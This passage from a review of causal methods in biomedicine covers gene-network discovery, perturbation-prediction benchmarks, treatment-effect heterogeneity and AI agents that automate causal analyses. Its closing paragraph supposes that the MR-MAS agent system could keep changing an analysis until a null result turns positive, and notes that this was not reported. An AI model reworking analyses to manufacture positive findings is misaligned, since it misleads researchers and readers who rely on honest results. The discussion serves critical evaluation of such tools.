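The classic methods extracted very little from the data. Sortnregress, which Reisach's team had designed to expose a flaw, ranked above PC and GES in both kinds of cell. However, PC, GES and GIES were too slow for the full set of genes, so they were run on smaller groups and the results were merged. Any gene outside a group could then be a hidden common cause of genes inside it, which PC and GES cannot handle.

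The contest methods did much better, but they hardly do causal discovery in PC's sense. Mean Difference ranks pairs of genes by how much knocking down one changes the average activity of the other. The benchmark measures nearly the same thing in the reserved cells, so a high score shows mainly that the experiments are repeatable. Guanlab trains a classifier to recognise pairs of genes whose activity is correlated in a mixture of normal and knocked-down cells.

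Neither of the benchmark's own measures distinguishes direct effects from those that pass through other genes. The databases are not fully independent evidence, because the team kept only the known interactions that the knock-down data supported.

The latest comparison, Sprengel and Velten's *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (2026), tested six methods on simulated cells and on real melanoma cells, and its results were no more encouraging. In clean simulations with 10 genes, two modern causal methods, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a measure similar to F1, while Mean Difference scored 0.80. With 40 genes and realistic measurement noise, Mean Difference scored higher.

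The methods produced very different graphs from the melanoma cell data. For 40 genes chosen for their good data, the two most similar graphs shared 28% of their combined links, and both came from variants of DCDI. For all 221 genes, no two graphs shared more than 4.8%, so at most one of them can be close to the truth.

Speed is also still a problem. *SCOUT* (2026), which allows for feedback loops, could analyse only 61 of the roughly 20,000 genes. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) covers 200 genes and compares its graph with a map of where regulatory proteins attach to DNA. The paper notes that attachment does not prove an effect on the gene's activity.

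### Predicting experiments nobody has run

Another approach predicts how a cell would respond to a change in a gene without first building a causal graph. Several deep-learning models do this, including foundation models trained on millions of cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven such models with methods too simple to represent real biology.

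One test used cells in which experimenters had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple method ignored the pairs and added up the single effects:

activity with A and B boosted = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this sum. The sum can't predict interactions, where two genes together do something unexpected, but the models were no better at finding these than a rule that always predicts no change.

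A second test measured how well the models predicted the effects of altering genes that had not been altered in their training data. No deep-learning model consistently did better than predicting the average response to the alterations in that data. The best method was a simple linear model trained on knock-downs in another type of cell. Pre-training on millions of unaltered cells helped only a little, so data from interventions seem to matter more here than the size of the model.

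The models probably looked good in earlier studies because they were compared with weak competitors. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, compared it with a rule that predicts no change, a network-based method, and a deep-learning model that was not designed for unseen genes.

Later studies disagree. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a Pfizer study, also found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as three leading models on ten datasets. But *A Systematic Comparison of Single-Cell Perturbation Response Prediction Models*, which covers nine models and 17 datasets, finds that foundation models often outperform simpler ones, though their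 predictions tend towards the population average. According to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, the question is still open.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers evaluate the models. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) reports that the models' ranking depends on which genes are chosen, how error is measured and how the data are split. Average error is a poor measure for drug discovery, because a model that predicts nearly the same response whichever gene is altered can have a small error and still be useless for deciding which gene to target. *PerturBench* (Wu et al., 2025) therefore recommends also checking whether a model ranks the alterations correctly.

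### Choosing what to test next

At most two experiments would settle the three-variable example, which no amount of passive data could do. If silencing the gene reduces inflammation, the first graph is right. If it does not, researchers can suppress inflammation. If the disease then recedes, inflammation causes the disease; otherwise, the disease causes inflammation.

A knock-down does not show whether an effect is direct, but this may not matter for choosing a drug target, because a drug can work through intermediate steps. The type of cell matters more. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* found that the effects of inhibiting a protein depended on the cells' biological background, and further experiments supported this. So a result from leukaemia cells in a dish may not hold in a patient's arteries or brain.

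Supporters of these methods can reasonably reply that imperfect predictions still help researchers choose experiments. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that adding predicted knock-downs to real ones helped network methods miss fewer effects. Harvard Medical School describes PDGrapher, a model that proposes which genes to target to return diseased cells to a healthy state. In tests on 19 datasets from 11 types of cancer, PDGrapher identified targets of effective drugs that its developers had withheld from training.

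PDGrapher also proposed targets for lung cancer, including TOP2A and KDR, according to BioTechniques' *Novel AI drug discovery tool predicts more accurate treatment ‘recipes’*. Approved chemotherapies already act on TOP2A, and recent laboratory studies had suggested it as a target in lung cancer. These results show that the model can rediscover good targets, which is easier than finding one that nobody suspected. The Erk–Akt link is stronger evidence of discovery because the experiment came after the prediction, but the prediction concerned a signal inside cells, not a treatment.

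Even a fairly unreliable algorithm can save a laboratory a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 200 candidate genes affect a disease. If researchers test 20 at random, they will find one of the ten on average. If an algorithm's shortlist of 20 contains four of them, researchers who test those 20 will find four times as many. But the other 16 genes on the list don't affect the disease, so a company that chose one gene from the list for a drug programme without testing it first would have an 80% chance of picking the wrong target.

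## Can causal methods show which patients a treatment will help?

Even a drug that acts on the right target may help some patients far more than others. Doctors want to give it only to patients whose benefit will justify the side effects, but many models sold for this purpose predict only how ill a patient will become.

Suppose drug 1 cuts everyone's risk of death by a quarter, while drug 2 works only in people with a particular marker:

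| Patients | Risk without the drug | Risk with it | Risk ratio | Deaths prevented per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1, marker A present | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 10 |
| Drug 1, marker A absent | 10% | 7.5% | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Drug 2, marker B present | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 10 |
| Drug 2, marker B absent | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |

Marker A is prognostic, meaning it forecasts the outcome, while marker B is predictive, meaning it forecasts the benefit from a particular treatment. Untreated people have the same risk with or without marker B, so it would not help a model forecast their deaths.

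A prognostic marker can still guide treatment. Drug 1 has the same relative effect in everyone, but it prevents four times as many deaths among people with marker A. If it also caused serious bleeding in 5 of every 100 patients, it might be worth taking only for people with marker A. Every prognostic marker changes the absolute benefit in this way, so researchers usually call a marker predictive only if it also changes the relative effect.

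To tell whether a marker identifies patients the treatment helps or patients with mild disease, researchers need data on untreated patients. If every patient in a hospital's records had taken drug 2, those with marker B would have died half as often as the others, but the records would show the same pattern for a marker of mild disease.

### The effect among similar patients

The quantity that doctors need is the conditional average treatment effect:

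E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a patient would have with and without the treatment, and E is the average. X stood for the treatment in earlier formulas, but here it stands for the patient's recorded characteristics, as is usual in this field, and T stands for the treatment. For people with marker A, drug 1 changes the risk of death by 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10.

Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, call a treatment's predicted effect on a patient the individualised treatment effect, but it is an average over everyone with the same characteristics. Drug 1 might save 10 of every 100 people with marker A and harm nobody, or save 15 and kill 5. In both cases, a trial of any size would find death rates of 30% with the drug and 40% without it, because each patient's outcome is seen only with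 the drug or only without it. For the same reason, nobody can check the predicted effect on a single patient.

### How causal forests and the R-learner work

The simplest approach, called a T-learner, trains one model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, then subtracts one forecast from the other. Small errors in the forecasts can become large errors in the difference. If the models forecast 33% and 37% when the correct figures are 30% and 40%, each is wrong by only three points, but the estimated benefit is four points instead of ten.

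A causal forest looks for differences in the effect directly:

1. Take a random sample of the patients and divide it into two halves.
2. In the first half, find the characteristic and cut-off that separate patients into two groups with the most different treatment effects. Divide each group again in the same way until the groups are small. The result is a tree.
3. Estimate the effect in each final group using only the second half. The first half would exaggerate the differences, because chance helped to determine where the tree divided it.
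4. Repeat this with thousands of random samples.
5. For a new patient, give each earlier patient a weight according to how often the two fall into the same final group. Then compare treated with untreated patients, using these weights.

The R-learner, which Xinkun Nie and Stefan Wager published in 2021, first removes whatever the patient's characteristics can explain without reference to the effect:

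1. Train a model to forecast the outcome from the characteristics, ignoring treatment. Call its forecast m(X).
2. Train another to estimate the probability of treatment, e(X), which is the propensity score.
3. For each patient, calculate how far the outcome and the treatment differed from these forecasts, using models that were not trained on that patient.
4. Find the effect τ(X) that best explains the first difference by the second, by minimising

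Σ [ (Y − m(X)) − τ(X) × (T − e(X)) ]²

usually with a penalty for complexity. Suppose half the people with marker A take drug 1. Their forecast risk, ignoring treatment, is 35%. Those on the drug die 5 points less often than that, and their T − e(X) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The effect is therefore −0.05 / 0.5 = −0.10, as it should be. The untreated patients give the same answer with both signs reversed.

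In a randomised trial, e(X) is known. With ordinary medical records, both methods rely on the same assumptions as target-trial emulation, including that the records contain every confounder.

### Subgroups that arise by chance

These methods search through many possible groups, and some groups will appear to respond differently by luck. The chance of at least one false finding rises from 19% with four independent tests to 64% with 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64).

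Chance can also make a good drug look harmful in some subgroups. Suppose a drug works equally well in everyone, and a trial is large enough to expect a z-score of 3 overall, which is strong evidence. If researchers divide the patients into ten equal subgroups, the expected z-score in each is only 3 / √10 = 0.95. On average, the drug will appear harmful in 1.7 of the ten subgroups and significantly beneficial in only 1.6. ISIS-2, a 1988 trial of aspirin after heart attacks, demonstrated the problem by dividing patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared slightly harmful for people born under Gemini or Libra, and clearly beneficial for everyone else.

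A significant result in one subgroup and not in another is therefore no evidence that the treatment works differently in the two. Researchers have to test the difference itself, using an interaction test. If the difference between two halves of a trial is as large as the drug's average effect, detecting it takes four times as many patients as detecting the average effect. This is because each half gives an estimate with twice the variance of the overall one, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again.

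Researchers can limit the number of tests by naming a few subgroups before seeing the results. When an algorithm searches freely for subgroups, they need to test its predictions instead, on patients whose data were not used in the search.

### Checking predicted benefits in stroke trials

Researchers can check predicted benefits in groups of patients. They train a model on some of a randomised trial's patients and sort the rest by predicted benefit. If the predictions are well calibrated, then among patients with a predicted benefit of ten percentage points, for example, the death rate should be about ten points lower in those assigned to the drug.

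A second measure, the c-for-benefit, shows how well a model ranks patients by how much they benefit from treatment. Researchers match each treated patient with an untreated one who has a similar predicted benefit, and take the difference in their outcomes as the pair's observed benefit. The score is the probability that, of two pairs with different observed benefits, the pair with the larger observed benefit also had the larger predicted benefit. As with the AUC, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

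Chen and colleagues applied both checks to 17 methods, using two trials of aspirin soon after a stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. They trained the methods on two-thirds of a trial and tested them on the remaining third. The c-for-benefit for death or dependency after six months, in the first trial, shows what happened:

| Method | Training patients | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| T-learner with random forests | 0.97 | 0.49 |
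| T-learner with logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Causal forest | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Of the 16 methods with a calibration score, 14 did worse on the test patients than assuming the treatment had the same effect on everyone. Training on one trial and testing on the other gave no better results. Yet even the simple methods predicted patients' outcomes accurately, so a model can predict risk well without being able to predict who will benefit from treatment.

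The methods may have failed because there was little difference in patients' responses to find. Early aspirin prevents only about one death or further stroke per 100 patients, and that benefit may be similar for everyone. But in simulations of 20,000 patients whose responses did differ, causal forests performed poorly, while logistic regression succeeded when its equation had the right form. Chen and colleagues did not test the R-learner, and they acknowledge that the trial data may have lacked the patient characteristics that affect response.

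### Forecasting remission in schizophrenia

Predicting outcomes in a new trial is a harder test for a model than predicting them for new patients from the same trial. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five trials that had randomly assigned people with schizophrenia to an antipsychotic or a placebo. They trained models on 217 predictors to forecast which of 1,513 patients would be in remission after four weeks. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

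| Tested on | Average balanced accuracy | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The training patients | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| A different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| The fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may differ too much between trials, that the trials may not have collected the right data, or that outcomes may depend on local circumstances.

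*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' failures to having too many predictors. The study used only 33, mostly symptom ratings, and drew training and test patients from the same pool of 18 trials, so that differences between trials could not explain a failure. One type of model scored 0.61, but only 0.53 after the researchers added 104 made-up predictors that contained no information. A combination of five models, trained on 4,384 patients, scored 0.68 on three trials not used in training. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025), models trained on one group of patients with psychosis scored 0.64 to 0.66 when forecasting remission in another. Models can apparently forecast remission in new trials, though not very well.

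However, none of these scores measures benefit from treatment. Among the patients whom Hieronymus and colleagues could assess after four weeks, 36% of those on antipsychotics and 31% of those on placebo were in remission. If the two groups were comparable and the drugs prevented nobody's remission, about 31 of every 36 patients in remission on a drug would have been in remission without it. Even a model that predicted remission perfectly could therefore mostly identify patients who did not need the drug.

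### A marker for hormone therapy in prostate cancer

Prostate cancer provides a better example of a predictive marker. Many men who have radiotherapy also take hormone therapy to suppress testosterone. It reduces the risk that the cancer will spread, but it can cause hot flushes, loss of libido, muscle loss and brittle bones. Most of these men would never develop distant tumours even without hormone therapy.

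Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, trained a neural network on biopsy images and clinical data to predict which men benefit from a short course of hormone therapy. The training data had the same flaw as the Covid-19 X-ray datasets. The men who received hormone therapy came from one trial and the men who didn't came from another, so the network could have learned a difference between the trials rather than an effect of the treatment.

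The researchers dealt with this by finalizing the model and its cut-off, then giving it to independent statisticians to test on another trial. That trial randomly assigned 1,594 men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy and followed them for a median of 14.9 years.

| Men | Number | Spread within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
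|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| Marker negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |
| All | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.64 (0.45–0.90) |

The interaction test compares the first two hazard ratios. Working back from the intervals, the standard errors of their logs are about 0.31 and 0.23, so

z = (log 0.34 − log 0.92) / √(0.31² + 0.23²) = −2.6

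which agrees with the reported p-value of 0.01. The marker was also prognostic, since positive men had about twice the rate of spread on radiotherapy alone. But that cannot account for the whole difference in benefit. If hormone therapy had the same hazard ratio of 0.64 in everyone, it would prevent spread in about 5 of every 100 positive men and 3 of every 100 negative men. The trial found about 10 and 0.5.

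The result is less certain for marker-negative men. The interval for their hazard ratio extends down to 0.59, so a useful benefit remains possible. The marker also did not identify men whose overall survival improved more with hormone therapy (p = 0.23 for the interaction), perhaps because many men in their seventies die of other causes first.

A second marker is meant to show which men with high-risk cancer benefit from longer hormone therapy. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, trained it on six trials and tested it on a seventh, which had randomly assigned men to 4 or 28 months. The longer course had a hazard ratio for spread of 0.55 in marker-positive men and 1.06 in marker-negative men, though the interaction was weaker than for the first marker (p = 0.04). The researchers conclude that about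 a third of men with high-risk cancer could safely avoid the extra two years. "Safely" is too strong, because the confidence interval for marker-negative men (0.61 to 1.84) includes a substantial benefit from the longer course. If doctors follow that advice, later records will contain little evidence about whether it was right, as with other self-fulfilling predictions.

In July 2025 the FDA, the American medicines regulator, authorised software from Artera, the company behind the short-course marker, in a category for cancer prognosis. Australian doctors are now studying how the company's test affects decisions. Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2026) report on the first 200 men in *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*. The test predicts both the cancer's spread within ten years and the benefit from hormone therapy. Of the 74 men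 who had planned to take hormones, 52 decided against them after the test, while 3 of the other 126 decided to start.

Thirty men were marker positive, but 17 of them declined hormone therapy. Most had a low forecast risk, with a median of 2.5%. Declining can be reasonable, because even if hormones cut a 2.5% risk by two-thirds, it falls by less than two percentage points. Although decisions changed, the study doesn't show that the test improves health, because it has no control group and no results yet on whether cancers spread. Two of the researchers work for Artera.

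The men in the validation trials also received lower doses of radiation than are usual today. Higher doses may leave less for hormone therapy to prevent. The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026) reports that a different test, based on gene activity, predicted benefit in a randomised trial with higher doses. This suggests predictive markers can still be useful with modern radiotherapy, but it does not validate Artera's test.

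All three validations used trials that had enrolled patients for another purpose. The 2026 review *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* describes the AI markers as promising but not fully ready for use. It warns that stored samples may come from unrepresentative patients and may not reflect how ordinary laboratories prepare and scan tissue.

### Subgroups in patient records

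Few treatments have several large trials with stored biopsies, so researchers also use patient records to look for effects that vary between patients. *Association between glucagon‐like peptide‐1 receptor agonists and risk of dementia*, a 2025 target-trial emulation, compared older adults with type 2 diabetes who took different drugs. GLP-1 drugs were associated with a lower risk of dementia than DPP-4 inhibitors but a higher risk than SGLT2 inhibitors. These associations showed no statistically significant differences between subgroups, but the researchers still suggest studying the patterns further.

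Such an analysis inherits any confounding in the average effect, which is a serious concern for diabetes drugs and dementia. It can also find false differences between subgroups if confounding is stronger in some than in others. Suppose a drug causes weight loss but has no effect on dementia, and doctors avoid giving it to patients over 75 who are already losing weight. In that age group, 5% of users and 10% of non-users have undiagnosed early dementia. If doctors soon diagnose half of the people with early dementia and 1% of everyone else, 3.5% of users and 5.9% of non-users get a diagnosis. The drug would then seem to prevent about 40% of dementia in older patients but none in younger ones, among whom early dementia is rare and doctors prescribe without regard to weight.

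A causal forest would find this pattern, and held-out records from the same database would confirm it, because they contain the same bias.

### Grouping patients by something the treatment changes

Even a randomised trial can produce false subgroup effects if researchers group patients by something measured after treatment began. Suppose a drug reduces inflammation but has no effect on survival. Each arm of a trial has 500 robust patients, of whom 10% die, and 500 frail ones, of whom 30% die. After a month on placebo, all the robust patients have low inflammation and all the frail ones have high. On the drug, half of the frail patients have low inflammation too.

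| Inflammation after a month | Deaths with the drug | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 125 of 750 (17%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| High | 75 of 250 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The drug appears to kill patients with low inflammation. In fact, it has only moved 250 frail people into that group. Inflammation after treatment is a collider:

drug → inflammation ← frailty

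The same error can occur with inherited genes. The retracted vitamin D study, for example, grouped people by a measure that still depended on their genetic variants. The usual safeguard in a trial is to group patients only by characteristics recorded before treatment. The prostate markers meet this condition because they come from biopsies taken before treatment.

Dropout can break the rule even when no one chooses to group patients. In the 18 trials that Hieronymus and colleagues pooled, 72% of the patients on antipsychotics stayed long enough for the four-week assessment, compared with 61% of those on placebo. If the sickest patients on placebo were the most likely to leave, the placebo patients who remained were healthier than the group that started, and the gap between 36% and 31% understates the drugs' effect.

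## Can AI carry out the causal analysis itself?

A causal analysis involves choosing a question, drawing a causal graph, getting the data, estimating the effect and judging whether the assumptions hold. In 2026 several teams presented AI agents that do much of this from a short instruction. These agents are language models that write and run code over many steps. The best ones are now quick and fairly reliable at preparing data and calculating estimates, but much weaker at judging assumptions.

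### Questions and graphs

Language models can easily find causal questions, but choosing the ones worth asking is harder. MRAgent, an AI agent from 2025, searches the literature on a disease for exposures that might cause it and passes each exposure-disease pair to a Mendelian randomisation analysis.

Language models can also propose causal graphs. The PC algorithm uses only numbers and often can't determine which way an arrow points. A language model can suggest a direction from the variables' names, because its training text covers much of what people have written about them. But a model that reproduces a well-known graph may just be repeating it from its training text.

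In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models recite causal graphs from memory by giving them a graph's name and variables but none of its links. The models supplied every link of Asia, a decades-old textbook graph about lung disease, and none of the links of four graphs published after their training data ended. One popular method of questioning a model about causes scored an F1 of 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on one of the new graphs, about Alzheimer's disease. When the researchers gave the PC algorithm the model's graph as a starting point, the Alzheimer's score rose to 0.67.

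A model can't recite the whole of a recently published graph from memory, but it may still recite familiar links within it. The Alzheimer's graph is also an imperfect standard, because it contains the links that at least two of five experts accepted, and the experts disagreed a good deal.

*DMCD* (2026) tested recall in other ways. Its developers asked their model to complete distinctive sentences from the papers behind each benchmark, and to name the paper from a list of variables. They found no sign that the model had memorised the graphs.

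Newer models still propose too many links. *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 among others, found that graphs from language models contained more of the true links than graphs inferred from data, but also more spurious ones. When researchers use a graph to choose confounders, an extra link may do less harm than a missing one, unless it leads them to adjust for a collider or for something the treatment changes.

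One way to control such errors is to require evidence for the model's output. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes a pipeline that draws a separate graph, with 14 variables on average, for each hospital patient and must support its output with quotes from the patient's chart. A reviewer can then check the graph against the chart.

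### TRIALSCOPE and the doctor's notes

Insurance claims and coded records leave out much of what doctors write down. González, Ueno and colleagues (2023), in *TRIALSCOPE*, present a system that extracts such facts and uses them to emulate cancer trials. It works in five stages:

1. Language models and simpler text-matching rules turn scanned reports and notes into a table of each patient's tumour, test results, fitness and drugs.
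2. A statistical model fills in missing values.
3. A program selects the patients who meet a trial's entry criteria.
4. A survival model with propensity-score weights estimates the hazard ratio.
5. Five checks test how stable the estimate is.

The researchers applied the system to the records of an American hospital network with about a million cancer patients. The language models extracted tumour details with an AUC above 0.96, and the notes added more than 12,000 lung cancer patients to those in the coded data. The notes were also the only source for performance status, a score of how far the illness limits daily life. This is likely an important confounder, because doctors may avoid giving harsh treatments to frail patients. The researchers estimate that the system is over 20 times faster than manual extraction and costs a tenth as much.

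They emulated 11 lung cancer trials, nine of which had a published hazard ratio for death, and judged all nine emulations consistent with the trial. Five of them show how much that verdict can cover:

| Trial | Hazard ratio in the trial (95% interval) | Emulated hazard ratio (95% interval) | Patients in the smaller emulated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAURA | 0.63 (0.45–0.88) | 0.61 (0.46–0.80) | 200 |
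| CHECKMATE057 | 0.73 (0.59–0.89) | 0.80 (0.61–1.05) | 152 |
| KEYNOTE024 | 0.63 (0.47–0.86) | 0.90 (0.70–1.16) | 180 |
| OAK | 0.73 (0.62–0.87) | 0.63 (0.38–1.06) | 41 |
| LUXLUNG6 | 0.90 (0.71–1.14) | 1.05 (0.65–1.69) | 37 |

The emulation of FLAURA closely matches the trial. In KEYNOTE024, the drug cut the death rate by more than a third, while the emulation's result was compatible with no benefit. The formula from RCT-DUPLICATE gives a z of about −1.8 for the difference between the two results, so chance could barely explain it. An emulation with around 40 patients in one group is so imprecise that it would agree with almost any trial.

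In a reply to the work, Dahabreh, Yeh and De Bartolomeis argue that automation cannot by itself remove bias in how the data arose. For example, the invented hospital's misleading estimate, made without a record of severity, would pass all of TRIALSCOPE's own checks. These test whether the recorded confounders balance after weighting, whether most patients could have received either treatment, whether the effect vanishes when treatments are shuffled at random, and whether it survives added noise and smaller samples. González and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounding remains a limitation.

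Extracting information from clinical notes helps when a doctor recorded the confounder. But it can introduce bias, for instance if a model extracts a symptom from a note written after treatment began and the analysis adjusts for it. *Information Set Emulation* (2026) proposes checking whether an extracted feature is admissible for its causal role before checking whether it improves the estimate.

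### From protocol to estimate

Even with a complete protocol, somebody has to find the right records. At the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, the core of the patient database alone has more than 150 tables. If a program dates the start of treatment by when a drug was prescribed, when it should use when nurses gave the doses, it will run without an error message but set the wrong time zero.

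Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VirtualTrialHarness*, built an agent that receives local instructions for each stage of the work. They tested it on simulated hospital databases, where they knew which patients belonged in each study. In the largest, with 1,024 tables, all systems received one clarification of the protocol and then revised their work:

| System | Programs that ran, of 48 | Fully correct patient groups, of 48 |
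|---|---|---|
| VirtualTrialHarness | 46 | 44 |
| HealthFlow, adapted | 41 | 1 |
| EmulatRx, adapted | 23 | 0 |

Most of the other systems' failed runs selected no patients, which a researcher would notice. A plausible group with the wrong start date would be harder to spot. The evaluation probably favours VirtualTrialHarness, since its developers designed the test and adapted the competitors. The test also began with a supplied protocol, so it does not show that an agent can choose the right comparison.

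Mendelian randomisation is easier to automate because the data are already publicly available as summaries. *MR-MAS* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that plan a study, download the genetic data, run the analysis, interpret the results, and draft and review a paper. A complete run took 25 to 79 minutes and cost between $0.53 and $7.55, depending on the language model.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on exposures whose effects are fairly well established. It found most of the accepted causes but missed the effect of LDL cholesterol on stroke. For ten exposure-outcome pairs considered implausible or non-causal, it reported no causal effects, while MRAgent reported three. Ten pairs are too few to establish a low error rate, since a system that wrongly reported effects for a quarter of such pairs would have about a 6% chance of making no errors on ten.

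Pre-trained effect estimators automate the calculation of treatment effects. Developers simulate a huge number of datasets with known treatment effects and train a network to estimate the effect from each dataset. The network can then produce an estimate for a new dataset in one pass, without anyone fitting a model to it. CausalPFN, a 2025 example, was trained on simulations with no unmeasured confounding. Such a network may save time and apply a better formula than a hurried analyst would choose, but its estimates depend on the same assumptions the analyst would have had to make.

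### Judging the assumptions

A test of judgement needs data with a known answer that the agent can't look up. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 research databases of 54,000 people each. Each had its own hidden causal graph for a heart disease and 2,941 proteins, which were labelled anonymously so that agents couldn't rely on published knowledge. The researchers planted misleading proteins, including some that the disease altered and some whose genetic variants affected the disease by another route. Agents had to measure the disease, find the proteins that caused it and say whether a drug should raise or lower each one. In some runs they could also buy simulated experiments.

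Opus 5, the best of nine agents, averaged 40 points out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 35. Both found 64% of the causal proteins, but no agent reliably recognised the misleading ones, even though the instructions named the kinds of bias to look for.

The score of 40 makes the agents look somewhat worse than they are. Full marks sometimes required an experiment that the agent had no budget for, and each protein had only one genetic instrument nearby, which prevented the usual comparison between variants. Newer models may do better. Still, a drug company that followed these agents would have had trouble telling its good targets from its bad ones.

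### The flood of Mendelian randomisation papers

Mendelian randomisation already shows what happens when an analysis becomes easy to run but still requires careful judgement. According to Biocompare, a science news site, an editorial in *eGastroenterology* counted 3,545 Mendelian randomisation studies in 2023 and over 6,600 in 2024. In *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, Hemani, Stender and colleagues (2025) looked through about a hundred recent papers and found signs of low quality in the large majority. Many examined pairs of variables without a good reason to expect a connection.

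Few of these papers report null results. McKeigue (2025), in *Contribution of incorrect statistical methods to the excess of false-positive results*, sampled 38 original studies, and 30 of them claimed support for a causal effect. The journal *Lipids in Health and Disease* alone was receiving about 60 two-sample studies a month in 2024. *Reclaiming mendelian randomization from the deluge of papers and misleading findings* advises editors to reject any paper that contains only a two-sample analysis, partly because anyone can look up such results online.

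This began with public genetic data, free software and pressure to publish, not with AI tools. *Using the MR-Base platform to investigate risk factors and drug targets*, from 2019, already offered users "millions of potentially causal associations" to explore. Hemani and colleagues report that the platform's annual users rose from about 20,000 in 2020 to 150,000 in 2025. About 90% of the new users were in China, where the incentives to publish are particularly strong. They also describe paper mills, companies that sell ready-made papers, using the same free tools, and they warn that careful Chinese researchers may suffer most from the resulting distrust.

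The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause. The rise from 3,545 to 6,600 papers is equivalent to a doubling time of about 1.1 years. Chinese submissions of this kind to the *European Journal of Epidemiology* had been doubling every 1.2 years on average since 2015, and language models could not write a usable paper for most of that period. In November 2025, Hemani and colleagues wrote that language models were only then being added to these tools.

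Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, make a stronger case for AI's influence. They counted papers based on nine popular health datasets, which rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025. That was 11,577 more than the earlier trend predicted, an excess they attribute partly to AI-assisted writing and analysis. But they did not measure how many papers used AI, and paper mills could have expanded in those years for other reasons. Growth also varied between datasets, although researchers could use the same chatbots with any of them. Papers using CDC WONDER, an American source of death statistics, rose 17-fold, while papers using the Cancer Genome Atlas fell. AI has probably sped up the production of papers that already followed a template, but these studies can't show by how much.

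Some of the false findings come from the software. McKeigue reports that the standard code for the weighted median calculates its standard error incorrectly, which produces too many positive results. He also reports that the mistake was copied into two widely used packages and the MR-Base platform. He estimates that about 4,000 papers claiming a causal effect relied on this or other tests prone to false positives. MR-MAS also uses the weighted median, and its library of methods covers both packages, so it may repeat the error unless somebody has corrected the code.

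McKeigue therefore blames faulty statistics more than mass production, and thinks that a correct two-sample analysis can be informative without other evidence. But correcting the standard error does not remove the bias from variants that act through a confounder.

### Why every analysis has to be counted

Suppose an agent tests 10,000 pairs of exposures and diseases. At MR-MAS's average cost of $3.60 per pair, this would cost $36,000. If 100 of the pairs are causal and the agent detects 80 of them, it will also produce about 495 false positives at the usual 5% threshold. More than 85% of its discoveries would be wrong, even without any bias. Somebody could publish each discovery as a separate paper, and its p-value would look convincing to readers who didn't know about the other 9,999 tests.

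A Bonferroni correction would remove most of these errors, but applying it requires knowing how many tests were run. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in papers based on an American health survey. These papers often relate one factor to one disease without correcting for multiple testing.

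The count has to include different versions of the same analysis. In MR-MAS, reviewer agents score a draft on qualities including novelty and scientific significance, and the system can then return to planning or analysis. If a null result scores badly, the system could keep changing the analysis until it gets a positive one. Wei and colleagues do not report that this happened, and the system saves its scripts and results, so others could check.

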